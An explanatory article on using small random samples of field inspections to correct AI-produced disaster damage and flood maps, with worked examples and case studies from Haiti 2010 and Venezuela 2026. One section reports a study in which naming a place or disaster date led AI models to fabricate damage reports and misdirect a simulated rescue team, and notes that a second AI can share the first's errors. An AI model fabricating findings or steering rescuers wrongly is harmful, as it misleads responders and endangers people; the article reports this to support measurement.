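# Correcting large-scale AI assessments with a small number of ground-truth checks

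## The estimation problem and the vocabulary it needs

A situational assessment estimates the present state of many items, such as which buildings in a city have collapsed or which streets are under water. Emergency services need one after a disaster to decide where to send people. The US emergency management agency, FEMA (2020), lists situational assessment among the core capabilities of disaster response and describes its content as "decision-relevant information regarding the nature and extent of the hazard".

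AI systems can now produce such an estimate for every building in a region within hours. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz et al., 2026), a report on Microsoft's platform for this work, describes the response to the August 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii. Satellite images became available at 9 a.m., and the building-by-building assessment went out by 1 p.m. The report also describes the maps as aids for setting priorities, not a replacement for validation in the field.

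An AI estimate, which statisticians would call a proxy, is the value the system gives each item at low cost, such as "severely damaged" for a building. Nobody knows how wrong these estimates are. A ground-truth check is an expensive measurement of one item, usually made by a person on site. It is close to the truth, but only a few items can be checked. The problem is how to use those few checks to make the estimates for all the other items more useful.

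### A district of 20,000 buildings

Take an invented district after an earthquake. It has 20,000 buildings. An AI system has processed the satellite images and flags 4,000 buildings as severely damaged; the other 16,000 are unflagged. The relief team can afford 400 inspections. This is the true state of the district, which the team does not know:

| | Severely damaged | Not severely damaged | All |
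|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Unflagged | 1,600 | 14,400 | 16,000 |
| All | 4,600 | 15,400 | 20,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, here 3,000 of 4,000, or 75%. "Miss rate" will mean the share of unflagged items that are truly positive, a quantity whose standard name is the false omission rate: 1,600 of 16,000, or 10%. Ten percent sounds like the smaller problem, but the unflagged group is four times as large, so the misses outnumber the false alarms by 1,600 to 1,000. (Elsewhere "miss rate" usually means the share of truly damaged buildings that the AI fails to flag, which in the district is 1,600 of 4,600, or 35%. Disaster mappers often quote the complement of that, recall, the share of truly damaged buildings that the AI does flag: 3,000 of 4,600, or 65%. The 10%, the 35% and the 65% all describe the same 1,600 missed buildings,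 and it is easy to take one for another.)

Bias is the part of an error that stays the same however often one repeats the procedure. In this example, the AI's count of 4,000 is 600 too low because of bias. One can also calculate the 600 by adding up the residuals for individual buildings. A residual is the checked value minus the AI estimate for the same item, so it is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a miss and 0 where the two agree. Over the whole district, the residuals add up to −1,000 + 1,600 = 600.

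The AI is right about 17,400 of the 20,000 buildings, or 87%, but that figure is nearly useless for judging its total. If it raised 600 more false alarms and changed nothing else, it would be right about only 84% of buildings, yet it would give the correct total of 4,600 because false alarms and misses would cancel.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) used surnames to predict the race of Florida voters, then computed turnout for each predicted group. The predictions were more accurate for the group "Other" (96%) than for Black voters (88%), but the turnout estimate was off by 1.7 percentage points for "Other" and only 0.1 points for Black voters.

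### Why more AI output does not help

Because AI estimates cost almost nothing, it is easy to respond to their errors by running the system again, adding a different model, or taking a vote. These steps reduce errors that differ from run to run or from model to model, but not errors that the runs or models share.

In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 27 current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, images of intact buildings at places that a disaster later struck. They varied one sentence in the request. Naming the place in that sentence, without mentioning a disaster, raised the average rate of false damage reports from 7.4% to 12.6%. The rate rose for 24 of the 27 models. Adding the date of the disaster increased the average shift to about 14 percentage points.

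A majority vote of all 27 models cut false alarms by 6.5 points on requests that named no place, so it removed mistakes that the models made separately. But the shift caused by the place and date was still 12.3 points. Asking one model five times and keeping only the unanimous answers also left the shift almost unchanged, at 13.0 points compared with 13.1.

If *k* AI judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their combined evidence equals that of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges and a correlation of 0.39, which made it equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding any number of similar judges would not bring that panel to 2.6. Better models may not help much either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially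 higher correlation among more accurate models.

Having an AI label more items does not correct bias in the estimate, and it makes the biased estimate look more certain. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, had a language model label 35,618 job postings as remote or not, and used the labels to estimate the pay premium for remote jobs. The estimate was nearly 40% too low. Labelling ten times as many postings would leave that bias in place and shrink the reported uncertainty by two thirds. Farahat redrew the sample 200 times at its full size, and the stated range never contained the true value.

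### What 400 checks can measure

A random sample is a set of items picked by a chance mechanism, such as 400 building numbers that a computer draws from the list of 20,000. The inclusion probability is the chance, known in advance, that a given item enters the sample. Here it is 400/20,000, or 2%, for every building, so each inspected building represents 50 buildings on the list.

Each building's chance of being selected has to be known, and improvised surveys fail this requirement. If an inspection team picks 400 buildings along the passable roads, nobody can say what chance a house behind the landslide had of being included, even if the team feels it chose at random. Dick Brus's textbook chapter *Introduction to probability sampling* explains that haphazard selection leaves these inclusion probabilities unknown, so the analyst cannot base estimates on the sampling design and has to assume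 a model of how conditions vary from place to place.

With a proper draw, the 400 inspections will on average include 80 flagged buildings, 60 of them severely damaged, and 320 unflagged buildings, 32 of them severely damaged. Each inspected building stands for 50 in the district, so the average estimate is 92 × 50 = 4,600 damaged buildings. A single draw will usually miss this figure. The variance is the average squared distance of a result from its mean over repeated draws, and for the count of damaged buildings in the sample it is about 71. The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of the miss, which is 8.4 buildings in the sample, or about 420 in the district total.

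A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so a draw with 92 damaged buildings gives roughly 3,800 to 5,400. A draw with 80 gives an estimate of 4,000 and a range of about 3,200 to 4,800, which still contains the true value of 4,600. A draw with only 70 gives about 2,750 to 4,250, which misses it. The 95% describes the method over repeated draws, and the team cannot tell whether its own draw is one of the 5% that miss. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) defines coverage the same way for an AI system's answers, where a check is a grade that somebody has to assign.

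The standard error depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the district. In a region of two million buildings with the same share of damage, 400 inspections would still give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many inspections, 1,600 instead of 400.

A standard error of 420 is also not much better than an AI count that is off by 600. With fewer than about 200 inspections, a team that relied on its sample alone would typically miss by more than the AI does. But the team can estimate the sample's error from the sample itself, which it cannot do with the AI count alone. Discarding either source would waste information, and some estimators combine the AI's 20,000 values with the 400 residuals.

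### Sending every inspector to the flagged buildings

Suppose the team uses all 400 inspections on buildings the AI flagged, chosen at random, which probably feels like the most natural approach. About 300 turn out to be severely damaged and 100 do not. The team estimates the precision at 75%, give or take 4 points, and concludes that about 3,000 of the 4,000 flagged buildings are severely damaged.

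If it then reports 3,000 as the district's total, that figure will be 1,600 too low, whereas the raw AI count was 600 too low. The 400 field inspections also make the less accurate figure look more credible. All 1,600 missed buildings are in the unflagged group, which had an inclusion probability of zero in this design, so inspecting more flagged buildings would not find any of them.

Farahat's job postings are a real example of the same problem. The language model's false-positive rate, the share of non-remote jobs it labelled as remote, was below 1% in every group of postings, and the model would have passed the usual validation, which is to read a sample of flagged records. But it had missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those jobs also paid better than the remote jobs it caught, because the model tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings are more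 often for well-paid jobs. Misses take many checks to find because they are spread thinly through the unflagged records, which are nearly all of the records. In the district, an inspector has to visit ten unflagged buildings, on average, to find one miss.

### Four uses of a check

So far the goal has been to estimate the total, but that is only one of four purposes a team might have for its inspections. A set of buildings that is ideal for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

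Correcting a total does not depend on any particular building, but every building, flagged or unflagged, must have had a known chance of selection. The same approach works for household surveys. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), a model predicts how people would answer, and a small probability sample of real respondents is used to correct the predictions, which cannot support population estimates without such a sample.

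Mapping local conditions asks for more. A team that knows the total is about 4,600 still does not know which neighbourhoods hold the 1,600 missed buildings. It has to carry what it learned at the inspected buildings over to the ones nearby or the ones that look similar, and for that it needs a statistical model, which changes what a good sample is. Brus gives an example in another chapter, *Introduction to sampling for mapping*. If the quantity on the map follows a straight line in some proxy, the best places to measure are those with the very lowest and very highest proxy values, and in his example this choice cuts the standard error of the slope from 0.118 to 0.050. It is a fine sample for drawing the line. As a basis for the kind of total and interval described above it would not do, since the places in the middle had no chance of selection. (Where a survey has to serve both purposes,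 Brus recommends equal inclusion probabilities with the sample well spread over the area.)

A check can also change a decision, and then one particular building may matter a great deal. If the team plans to open a school as a shelter and the AI hasn't flagged it as damaged, one inspection can keep people out of an unsafe building, though it adds almost nothing to the estimate for 20,000 buildings. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the models had one search-and-rescue team to send to either a damaged site or an intact one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the name of a place with a well-known disaster and the damaged site had an unremarkable name than when the names were swapped. Someone who looked at both sites before the team left would have caught the error, whereas a visit a day later would only have added data for the estimate.

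The last use is supervising the AI system, where the inspectors are measuring the system more than the district. They want to know whether the precision is still 75% and the miss rate still 10% after the next satellite pass, or in the next valley, where people build differently. A second AI system may miss the first one's mistakes if it makes the same ones, a problem that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) analyzes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. Both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the errors overlap completely. In either case, an observer sees only that the two models agree. Some shared errors can be detected because both models accept two statements that contradict each other, but finding out how many others remain requires checks on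 the ground.

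## Earthquake damage estimates and what field checks did to them

After a few earthquakes, engineers have inspected on foot buildings whose damage had already been graded from overhead images. The fullest record comes from Port-au-Prince in 2010. People graded the images there, but their map was a proxy in the same sense as an AI map. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, AI systems did much of the grading, and the first figures came out long before anyone could inspect more than a fraction of the buildings.

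### Seeing damage from above

The most common method compares pictures taken before and after the earthquake. The World Bank's *2010 Haiti Earthquake Final Report*, produced with the company ImageCat, describes what a trained analyst looks for. Rubble looks bright and rough, a fallen roof seems to shift when the analyst flips between the two pictures, and a changed shadow may mean that a building has lost a storey. In Haiti, analysts had to avoid mistaking unfinished houses that never had a roof, or mud and building materials on empty lots, for earthquake damage.

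Neural networks do the same comparison faster. *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, a public collection of AI damage maps, relies mainly on fAIr, a tool from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team. One network traces the outline of every building on the earlier image. A second compares the two images and grades the damage as none, minor, major or destroyed. It learned the grades from labelled pictures of past disasters. It is hard to know beforehand whether such a model will work in a new city. When an earthquake hit Myanmar in March 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab built a model for Mandalay alone because it thought places, disasters and images vary too much for a standard model, Fortune (2025) reported. The lab also had to wait for clouds to clear before it could get usable images of the city.

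Photographs taken from straight above show mostly roofs, whether a person or an AI reads them. If the ground floor gives way and the floors above come down in one piece (a soft-storey collapse), the roof can look intact, only a few metres lower. Concrete buildings are prone to this. *Port-au-Prince Earthquake Damage Assessment using Pictometry* (Spence and Saito, 2010) points out that a reinforced-concrete roof is a continuous slab that can stay whole when its supports fail. Photographs taken at an angle from an aircraft also show some walls, but trees and neighbouring buildings hide others.

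Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Echoes from two passes match closely if nothing on the ground has changed, but less closely where a building has collapsed. The degree of match is called coherence, and researchers map probable damage by finding where it fell. But coherence also falls for reasons unrelated to earthquakes, and one cell of data from Sentinel-1, the European radar satellites that researchers used in Venezuela, can be larger than a house, so the method suits neighbourhoods better than individual buildings.

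A third kind of estimate combines a map of how hard the ground shook with an inventory of the buildings there, by type and value. It needs no pictures of the damage. Engineers have curves for each building type that give the expected damage at each level of shaking, and applying them to the inventory produces a total within hours. This method can't show which of two identical buildings on a street fell down, and any errors in the inventory carry over into the total. ACAPS's *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026) notes that Venezuela's last census dates from 2011.

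### Counting ruins in Port-au-Prince

The Haitian earthquake struck on 12 January 2010, and a satellite photographed Port-au-Prince the next morning at a resolution of 50 centimetres. On 16 and 17 January, a small team of analysts examined about 130 square kilometres of these images and marked 5,189 buildings as collapsed. Aircraft then took photographs at a resolution of 15 centimetres, and a much larger group used them to count 19,785 destroyed or very heavily damaged buildings in greater Port-au-Prince.

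According to the World Bank report, the quick count found about a quarter as many buildings as the later count from aerial photographs. This comparison is rough because the second count covered a larger area, about 350 square kilometres, and included very heavily damaged buildings that were still standing. The first team had left those out because it was working for search and rescue. Only 13,628 of the 19,785 buildings in the second count were graded "destroyed". The quick count is 38% of that smaller number, and the share would be higher if both counts had covered the same area.

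Still, the satellite images clearly did not show much of the damage. Early field reports already suggested that the team had missed many destroyed buildings. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre read the same images independently and had found only about 3,000 buildings when the two teams compared results, even though it was counting severe damage as well as collapse.

The larger group was GEO-CAN, a network of over 600 volunteer engineers and scientists from 23 countries. Its organisers divided the map into 500-metre squares. A volunteer took one square, compared the pictures, traced the outline of each ruined building and graded its damage on the European Macroseismic Scale, which runs from 1 (negligible to slight damage) to 5 (destruction). The volunteers marked only grades 4 and 5. By mid-February they had extended the map to Carrefour, Léogâne and several other towns, and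 had marked 29,056 buildings.

The official joint assessment combined this work with that of the Joint Research Centre and the UN's satellite unit, UNOSAT. Its total was about 60,000 buildings in the same two grades, twice the volunteers' total. The World Bank report attributes the gap to the GEO-CAN organisers' instruction to mark a building only if the volunteer was confident. Such a rule raises precision but leaves more damaged buildings unmarked.

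### From 29,056 buildings to 159,322

Planners also needed to know about lesser damage, which vertical photographs rarely show. ImageCat estimated it from small surveys.

ImageCat first divided the city by land use and, for each type of area, took a sample in which every building had been graded, not just the ruins. In commercial districts, engineers had graded 96 buildings on foot. In residential areas, high walls kept surveyors out, so ImageCat used grades that Spence and Saito's firm had assigned from oblique aerial photographs. These covered 238 buildings in dense housing, 93 in low-density housing and 52 in shanty towns. Each sample gave the share of buildings in each of the five grades.

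The last step scaled up the aerial count. If *p*₃, *p*₄ and *p*₅ are the shares of the sample in grades 3, 4 and 5, and the volunteers marked *n*₄ + *n*₅ buildings in that type of area, then

estimated number in grade 3 = *p*₃ / (*p*₄ + *p*₅) × (*n*₄ + *n*₅).

In dense housing, 11% of the sample was in grade 3 and 19% was in grades 4 and 5 together. The volunteers had marked 4,569 buildings there, so the estimate for grade 3 was 11/19 × 4,569, or 2,645. Grade 1 had 62% of the sample, and the same calculation gave 14,909. Across all land uses, this method scaled the 29,056 marked buildings up to an estimated 159,322, 82% of which no volunteer had marked. The joint assessment applied the same distributions to its larger count and reached 298,739.

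This was a sensible thing to do in a hurry, and better than reporting no lesser damage at all, but it has several weak points. The formula assumes that the volunteers found every building in grades 4 and 5. If they found half, then the estimates for all the lower grades are also half of what they should be. The distributions have no row for undamaged buildings either. The survey from oblique photographs recorded "no visible damage" and had no separate grade 1, so a good many undamaged houses probably entered the total as slightly damaged ones. (The World Bank report itself recommends looking into a "no damage" category.)

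The samples were also small. In the shanty towns, 13 of the 52 sampled buildings (25%) were in grades 4 and 5, and dividing the 6,067 marked buildings by that share gave a total of about 24,000. Even if the 52 were a proper random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 13% to 37%, so the total could be anywhere from about 16,000 to 46,000.

The choice of sites mattered too. ImageCat had directed the survey teams towards places with many ruins, and 51% of its commercial sample was in grades 4 and 5. In Spence and Saito's wider sample, the share was 33% for commercial areas and 28% for downtown. Part of that gap may reflect damage visible only from the ground. But if the surveyed blocks were worse than average, the multiplier for lesser damage was too small.

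### Checking the volunteers, and checking the check

Spence and Saito also used their oblique photographs to test the volunteers' map. They graded 1,241 buildings around 60 street intersections and looked up what GEO-CAN had recorded for each one:

| | Grade 4 or 5 in oblique photographs | Lower grade or no visible damage | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by GEO-CAN | 202 | 91 | 293 |
| Not marked | 116 | 832 | 948 |
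| All | 318 | 923 | 1,241 |

Precision was 69% and the miss rate 12%, close to the 75% and 10% in the invented district. False alarms and misses again partly cancelled out, so the volunteers' count of 293 was only 8% below 318. Spence and Saito called its estimate of the overall level of damage "rather good".

Many of the false alarms had simple causes. In half of the cases where the volunteers recorded destruction but the oblique photographs showed no damage, the outline covered two or more buildings, so an intact house received the same grade as its neighbour. Other false alarms were buildings under construction or roofs with timber stored on them.

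In April a British team of earthquake engineers, which included Saito, went to eight of the 60 sites and graded 124 buildings on foot. They put 46% in grades 4 and 5. Assessments of the same buildings from oblique photographs had put 29% in those grades, and the volunteers had put 17%. The photographs used to check the volunteers had therefore missed over a third of the severe damage. Of 72 buildings with no damage visible in the photographs, 16 were in grade 4 or 5. Twelve destroyed buildings had looked no worse than grade 3 from the air. Six of these were soft-storey collapses, and in four cases something had blocked the view.

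Suppose the district's relief team draws its 400 buildings at random but grades them from photographs that reveal only 63% of severe damage, as in Port-au-Prince. Its estimates would average about 2,900 severely damaged buildings instead of 4,600. The team couldn't detect this error from the confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in which buildings are drawn but not for damage the photographs miss.

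Spence and Saito suggested doubling the proportions from GEO-CAN's method, but I think their warning that they had too little ground data for reliable scaling factors is more important.

The 124 buildings checked on the ground give a factor of 2.7 on their own. Comparing the volunteers' assessments with oblique photographs of all 1,241 buildings, and then the photographs with ground checks of the 124, gives a factor of only 1.7. The difference suggests that the eight sites were not typical of the 60.

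A larger ground survey was under way by then. By mid-May, the UN's project office, UNOPS, had listed 11,000 buildings, 35% of them red-tagged as "unsafe". The survey teams had used GEO-CAN's map to skip areas where the buildings had plainly collapsed, which would lower the share of red tags among the rest, so the 35% figure does not show that 46% was too high.

### Why the accuracy figures disagree

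According to the World Bank report, over 90% of GEO-CAN's assignments were right. Boccardo and Giulio Tonolo, in *Haiti Earthquake Damage Assessment*, cite a validation of the joint assessment against about 6,000 geotagged ground photographs, which found an overall accuracy of only 60%. Two other studies they cite found 65% and 70%, but the four figures do not all measure the same thing.

Overall accuracy is the share of checked buildings that were graded correctly. A missed collapse, a false alarm and a confusion between neighbouring grades all lower it equally. In Spence and Saito's comparison, 49 buildings were put in grade 4 by one source and grade 5 by the other. These disagreements lower the overall accuracy but don't change the number of severely damaged buildings. Intermediate grades are the hardest to judge from above, so a scale with more of them will usually produce a lower score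 from the same images.

The 90% figure for the volunteers' assignments, by contrast, covers only the buildings they marked, not the ones they overlooked. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the 69% precision in the table above. About 90% of the marked buildings showed some visible damage in the oblique photographs, so the higher figure may reflect a more lenient standard of correctness. Like the 87% in the district, neither 60% nor 90% shows how far off the total was, but Boccardo and Giulio Tonolo report that analysts of vertical images tended to underestimate the damage.

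### Users in Haiti, and reports by text message

ImageCat later interviewed people at the agencies that had received the maps. UNOPS had made its own comparison and estimated the accuracy at 30%. It had no time to validate the data properly, so it hesitated to share them. Others complained that the files came without a statement of their limits, or that the data had been "parachuted in". Contractors delivered the aerial images on hard drives, and the building-by-building results as a download, about two months after the earthquake, when staff already had their own ways of working. One worry was that people without technical training would assume an official-looking map was accurate.

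Although the first count of collapsed buildings was the crudest product, the UN's humanitarian office found it particularly useful because it showed early on which areas were worst hit. The total was far too low, but that hardly mattered for this purpose as long as the shortfall was similar everywhere.

Haitians also reported from the ground by texting 4636 free of charge. Volunteers translated the messages from Creole, and a team organised from Boston placed urgent ones on a public map. The map ran on Ushahidi, a platform Kenyans had built to record violence after their December 2007 election. Moderators could mark a report as verified. Volunteers abroad couldn't visit the site, but they could compare a message with other reports or try to reach the sender.

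Such messages are good for finding a particular person who needs help, but they are a much weaker measure of damage. In *Crowdsourced Data Is Not a Substitute for Real Statistics* (2011), Patrick Ball, Jeff Klingner and Kristian Lum examined a claim that the density of messages predicted where buildings had collapsed. Places with more buildings had both more messages and more collapsed buildings. Once they accounted for the number of buildings, the messages added little or nothing to the prediction.

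### Venezuela, June 2026: counting buildings

Two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. Within about a week, there were several widely differing counts of damaged buildings.

The largest damage estimate came from Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who compared Sentinel-1 radar data and estimated that about 58,870 buildings across the affected region were likely damaged or destroyed. Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage* quotes their caution that nobody had verified the figure on the ground. Thairath's *Venezuela Earthquake Destroys 189 Buildings UN Estimates Over $6.7 Billion in Damages* (2026) gives the official count at the end of June as 774 buildings damaged or collapsed, about 1/76 of the radar estimate, with 189 of them completely destroyed. The early official count probably includes only buildings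 that officials had reached or heard about, whereas the radar figure includes any abrupt surface change that looks like damage.

The fAIr maps fall in between. They cover six areas with 220,350 buildings, of which the AI graded 821 as destroyed, 2,839 as having major damage and 18,409 as having minor damage. The damage count from these maps could therefore be 821 or 22,069, depending on which grades one includes. ACAPS, a humanitarian analysis group, advised readers to treat the satellite figures as a range, since the methods differed in the area they covered and in what they counted as damage. It also suggested more confidence where sources agree, which is reasonable for radar and optical images because they fail in different ways, but less reasonable for two AI systems that both assess damage from roofs.

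Caracas is the clearest example. The fAIr map of the city has 157,252 buildings, and the AI graded about 1% of them as destroyed or having major damage. The radar analysis detected no damage there, and Microsoft's building-level map in this collection does not cover the city. Yet Greater Caracas was among the worst-hit areas, and UN Geneva's *Venezuela quake* (2026) reports damage to around a third of the schools in the Capital District, though schools are not typical buildings and "damaged" may include cracks. The notes to the *2026 Venezuela earthquake* maps explain that damage in Caracas is largely interior or soft-storey, and that the map is only a screening aid for human review.

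The collection lists fAIr's map of La Guaira, on the coast, as validated. Microsoft's map also covers this area, but it marks damage only as yes or no, while fAIr's grades it. The validators were volunteers on MapSwipe, an app for sorting through images. They can catch an AI that mistakes a shadow for rubble, but like the AI, they would miss a collapse under an intact roof. The collection's validation layer leaves out the radar results because optical images cannot confirm them. By late July, government engineers were inspecting buildings to classify them as safe, in need of repair or unsafe. Comparing their findings with the maps, for both flagged and unflagged buildings, would give the precision and miss rate that the volunteers could not.

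### Venezuela: dollars and tonnes

On 26 June the UN's development programme (UNDP, 2026) made a first estimate of $6.7 billion in direct physical damage, using seismic modelling, satellite images and population data. The figure came from RAPIDA, its rapid assessment system, which combines satellite images and AI damage detection with models of shaking, data on what stood where, and engineering assumptions. According to Qehaja in *Better crisis data, faster recovery*, RAPIDA is meant to give an early picture within 72 hours, which field assessments can then correct.

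Less than two weeks later the UN's disaster risk office published a figure of $37 billion. UNDRR's *Analytical estimate of damages caused by the June 24, 2026 earthquakes* includes $13 billion for infrastructure such as roads, telecommunications and energy, which UNDP had left out. In late July the World Bank (2026) put the total at $19.6 billion and gave shares by type of asset. With infrastructure separated, the three estimates in billions of dollars look like this:

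| | Buildings and similar assets | Infrastructure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP, 26 June | 6.7 (range 4.7 to 8.7) | not included | 6.7 |
| UNDRR, early July | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| World Bank, 23 July | 14.3 | 5.3 | 19.6 |

Infrastructure explains less than half of the gap between the two UN figures. UNDRR's estimate for buildings alone, $24 billion, is still more than three times UNDP's and far outside UNDP's stated range. Much of the remaining gap may depend on the building inventory. UNDRR's $24 billion is about 3% of the value of all exposed buildings, which implies that they are worth about $800 billion. A change of one percentage point in the damage rate would therefore change the total by $8 billion, which is more than UNDP's whole estimate.

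According to GFDRR, the disaster-recovery facility that published the full assessment, the World Bank's figure also came from a remote method, which combined damage modelling with asset values. It therefore cannot serve as a correction of the other two estimates, although it is the latest and falls between them. UNDRR's estimate did not use ground inspections either. Because the three estimates disagree, at least two must be wrong, and their average is not a measurement. The government has since begun a formal assessment of damage, losses and recovery needs with international partners.

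Debris is the only quantity for which UNDP published a figure both before and after field checks. On 29 June, UNDP (2026) estimated 1.2 million tonnes of debris, about 915,000 from buildings and 332,000 from household goods. RAPIDA combined the AI's damage grades with each building's area and height and with local engineers' knowledge. A collapsed building that the AI misses adds no debris to such an estimate.

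In early July UNDP and the government began flying drones over the priority areas. Analysts can use drone images to build three-dimensional models of a neighbourhood and measure the rubble directly instead of inferring it from a damage grade. On 24 July UNDP (2026) raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes, after field surveys, drone images and further data from partners.

The first estimate was for the hardest-hit areas of La Guaira, while the July figure also includes the Capital District, so some or all of the 75% increase may come from the added area rather than from correcting the first estimate. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) describes the increase as a refinement through better images and field validation. If the district accounts for 200,000 tonnes, the original figure for La Guaira was some 700,000 too low, but if it accounts for 900,000, the field checks did not change La Guaira's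 total.

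## Flood maps and resident reports, and how they are checked

Unlike a collapsed building, floodwater may be gone by the time an inspector arrives weeks later, so people who check a flood map mostly look for the traces the water left. The mapping system marks square cells of land, often 20 or 30 metres wide, as flooded or dry, rather than grading buildings.

### Finding water from space

Calm water reflects a radar pulse away from the satellite, while soil and plants scatter part of it back, so open floodwater looks dark in a radar image. The EU's Global Flood Monitoring service (GFM) uses this effect to map floods worldwide from Sentinel-1, the radar satellites that researchers also used in Venezuela. The service needs no human operator and typically delivers a map within five hours of the image, as Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues (2025) report in *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1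 Global Flood Monitoring service*.

According to the Joint Research Centre's *Global flood monitoring annual product and service quality assessment report 2023* (2024), GFM runs three algorithms on the same image and marks a cell as flooded if at least two of them do. It then removes the water that is normally there, using several years of earlier images. An exclusion mask covers places where radar can't separate flooded from dry ground, such as cities, dense vegetation and steep slopes. The mask also covers sand and flat paved surfaces, because their echo can be as weak as that of water. Voting would not help in those places, since all three algorithms use the same misleading echo.

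In a city, walls reflect the radar pulse back to the satellite whether or not the street below is wet, and tall buildings cast radar shadows. In a forest, leaves and branches hide the ground. The state of an excluded cell is unknown, but adding up only the flooded cells treats it as dry.

Optical images work differently. Water absorbs nearly all near-infrared light and reflects a little green, whereas leaves reflect near-infrared strongly. *Cross Modal Distillation for Flood Extent Mapping* (2023) uses a standard index of this contrast to label water in images from Sentinel-2, an optical satellite mission:

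NDWI = (green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared),

where each term is the brightness of the cell in that colour. If water reflects 8% of green light and 2% of near-infrared, its index is 0.6. A field that reflects 8% and 40% has an index of −0.67. A threshold between the two values turns the image into a map. The drawback is cloud, which covers most optical images taken during a flood.

Newer AI models learn the difference from labelled examples. Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model from NASA and IBM, first trained on 4.2 million unlabelled satellite image tiles and then on 446 labelled tiles from 11 floods. It can process a new flood in under a minute, but the optical images it needs usually become available two or three days after the satellite takes them.

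Both methods record the water only at the moment the satellite passes. A river flood on a plain can last for weeks, but a flash flood can rise and drain between two passes. If the satellite passes after the peak, the map shows only the water that remains. The chance of recording a flood also depends on how many satellites are working. Two Sentinel-1 satellites were working from 2017 to 2021, then one failed, and a replacement restored the pair only in 2025. Hackl (2026), in *EuroFlood*, warns that a place with no flood in the European archive may still have flooded.

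### From the edge of the water to its depth

Images taken from above don't show how deep the water is, so software infers it from the edge of the flood. The depth at the edge is zero, so the ground there is as high as the water surface. For the archive that Hackl indexed, the software samples the ground height along the edge, interpolates a water surface between those points and subtracts the height of the ground beneath it. If the edge lies 12.0 metres above sea level and a house inside the flood stands at 11.2 metres, the water at the house is 0.8 metres deep. The same calculation can extend a flood into a masked area, such as a town, if the ground there is lower than the water surface.

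In tests at two river sites, typical errors were 0.28 to 0.62 metres relative to a computer simulation of the flow, rather than measured depths. Errors are larger in steep terrain because misplacing the flood edge changes the inferred water level more there. If the map puts the edge one 20-metre cell too far uphill, the inferred water surface is one metre too high on a 5% slope, but only two centimetres too high on a floodplain with a 0.1% slope.

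### How accurate the maps are

The usual score for flood maps is the critical success index (CSI), also known as intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of cells flooded in both the map and the reference, divided by the number flooded in either:

CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses).

Cells that are dry in both do not count, so a large dry area can't raise the score. By this measure, the AI in the invented earthquake district would score 3,000 / (3,000 + 1,000 + 1,600), or 54%, although it classifies 87% of the buildings correctly.

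GFM has a target score of at least 70%. In its assessment for 2025, published in July 2026, the Joint Research Centre tested the service on 12 floods. The service scored between 72.7% and 89.1% on ten of them, 67.0% on the flood in central Ireland and 63.4% on the one in coastal Ecuador. Two years earlier, it had scored 11.0% on a flood in Morocco and 18.1% on one in Myanmar. The two sets of floods differ, so the higher scores do not prove that the service improved. The Centre also mapped three floods with both an older and a newer version of the software, which gives better evidence of improvement. The newer version did significantly better on two and the same on the third.

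Even with a score of 70%, a map's total flooded area could be anywhere from 30% too small, if all the errors were misses, to 43% too large, if they were all false alarms.

In these assessments, the Centre compares GFM with independently produced maps of floods and normal water. For the 2023 edition, it chose test floods to represent conditions that are difficult for the algorithms, rather than choosing them at random, so their average score doesn't estimate GFM's performance on floods in general. The scores also exclude floods that the satellites did not capture, which Wagner and colleagues warn may be a significant percentage of all floods.

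*Evaluating Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) Service trade-offs* (Garg, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the service with high-resolution maps from the same day for 20 floods. GFM did well on large floods and worse on small, local ones. Many of the errors came from the layer showing where water is normally present, not from detecting water. GFM removes a real flood from its map if this layer wrongly marks the flooded field as normal water, and it reports a pond as a flood if the layer leaves the pond out. In the 2025 assessment, this layer scored only 31.3% in northern Togo and 38.9% in northern Thailand.

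For Prithvi, the most informative test is by Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*. They ran the model on 19 floods that were not in its training data. It was right about 90% of the cells on average, but its mean IoU was only 0.46. The researchers used two other satellite products as references, and these gave opposite pictures of the model's errors:

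| Reference | Floods | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFM (radar, floodwater only) | 19 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| OPERA DSWx (optical, all surface water) | 12 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Dividing recall by precision gives the mapped area relative to the reference. The model mapped roughly 1.8 times as much area as GFM and about 20% less than DSWx. Much of this difference arises because DSWx includes permanent rivers and lakes, while GFM excludes them. A relief agency would therefore need to decide whether to count permanent water before correcting the model's total.

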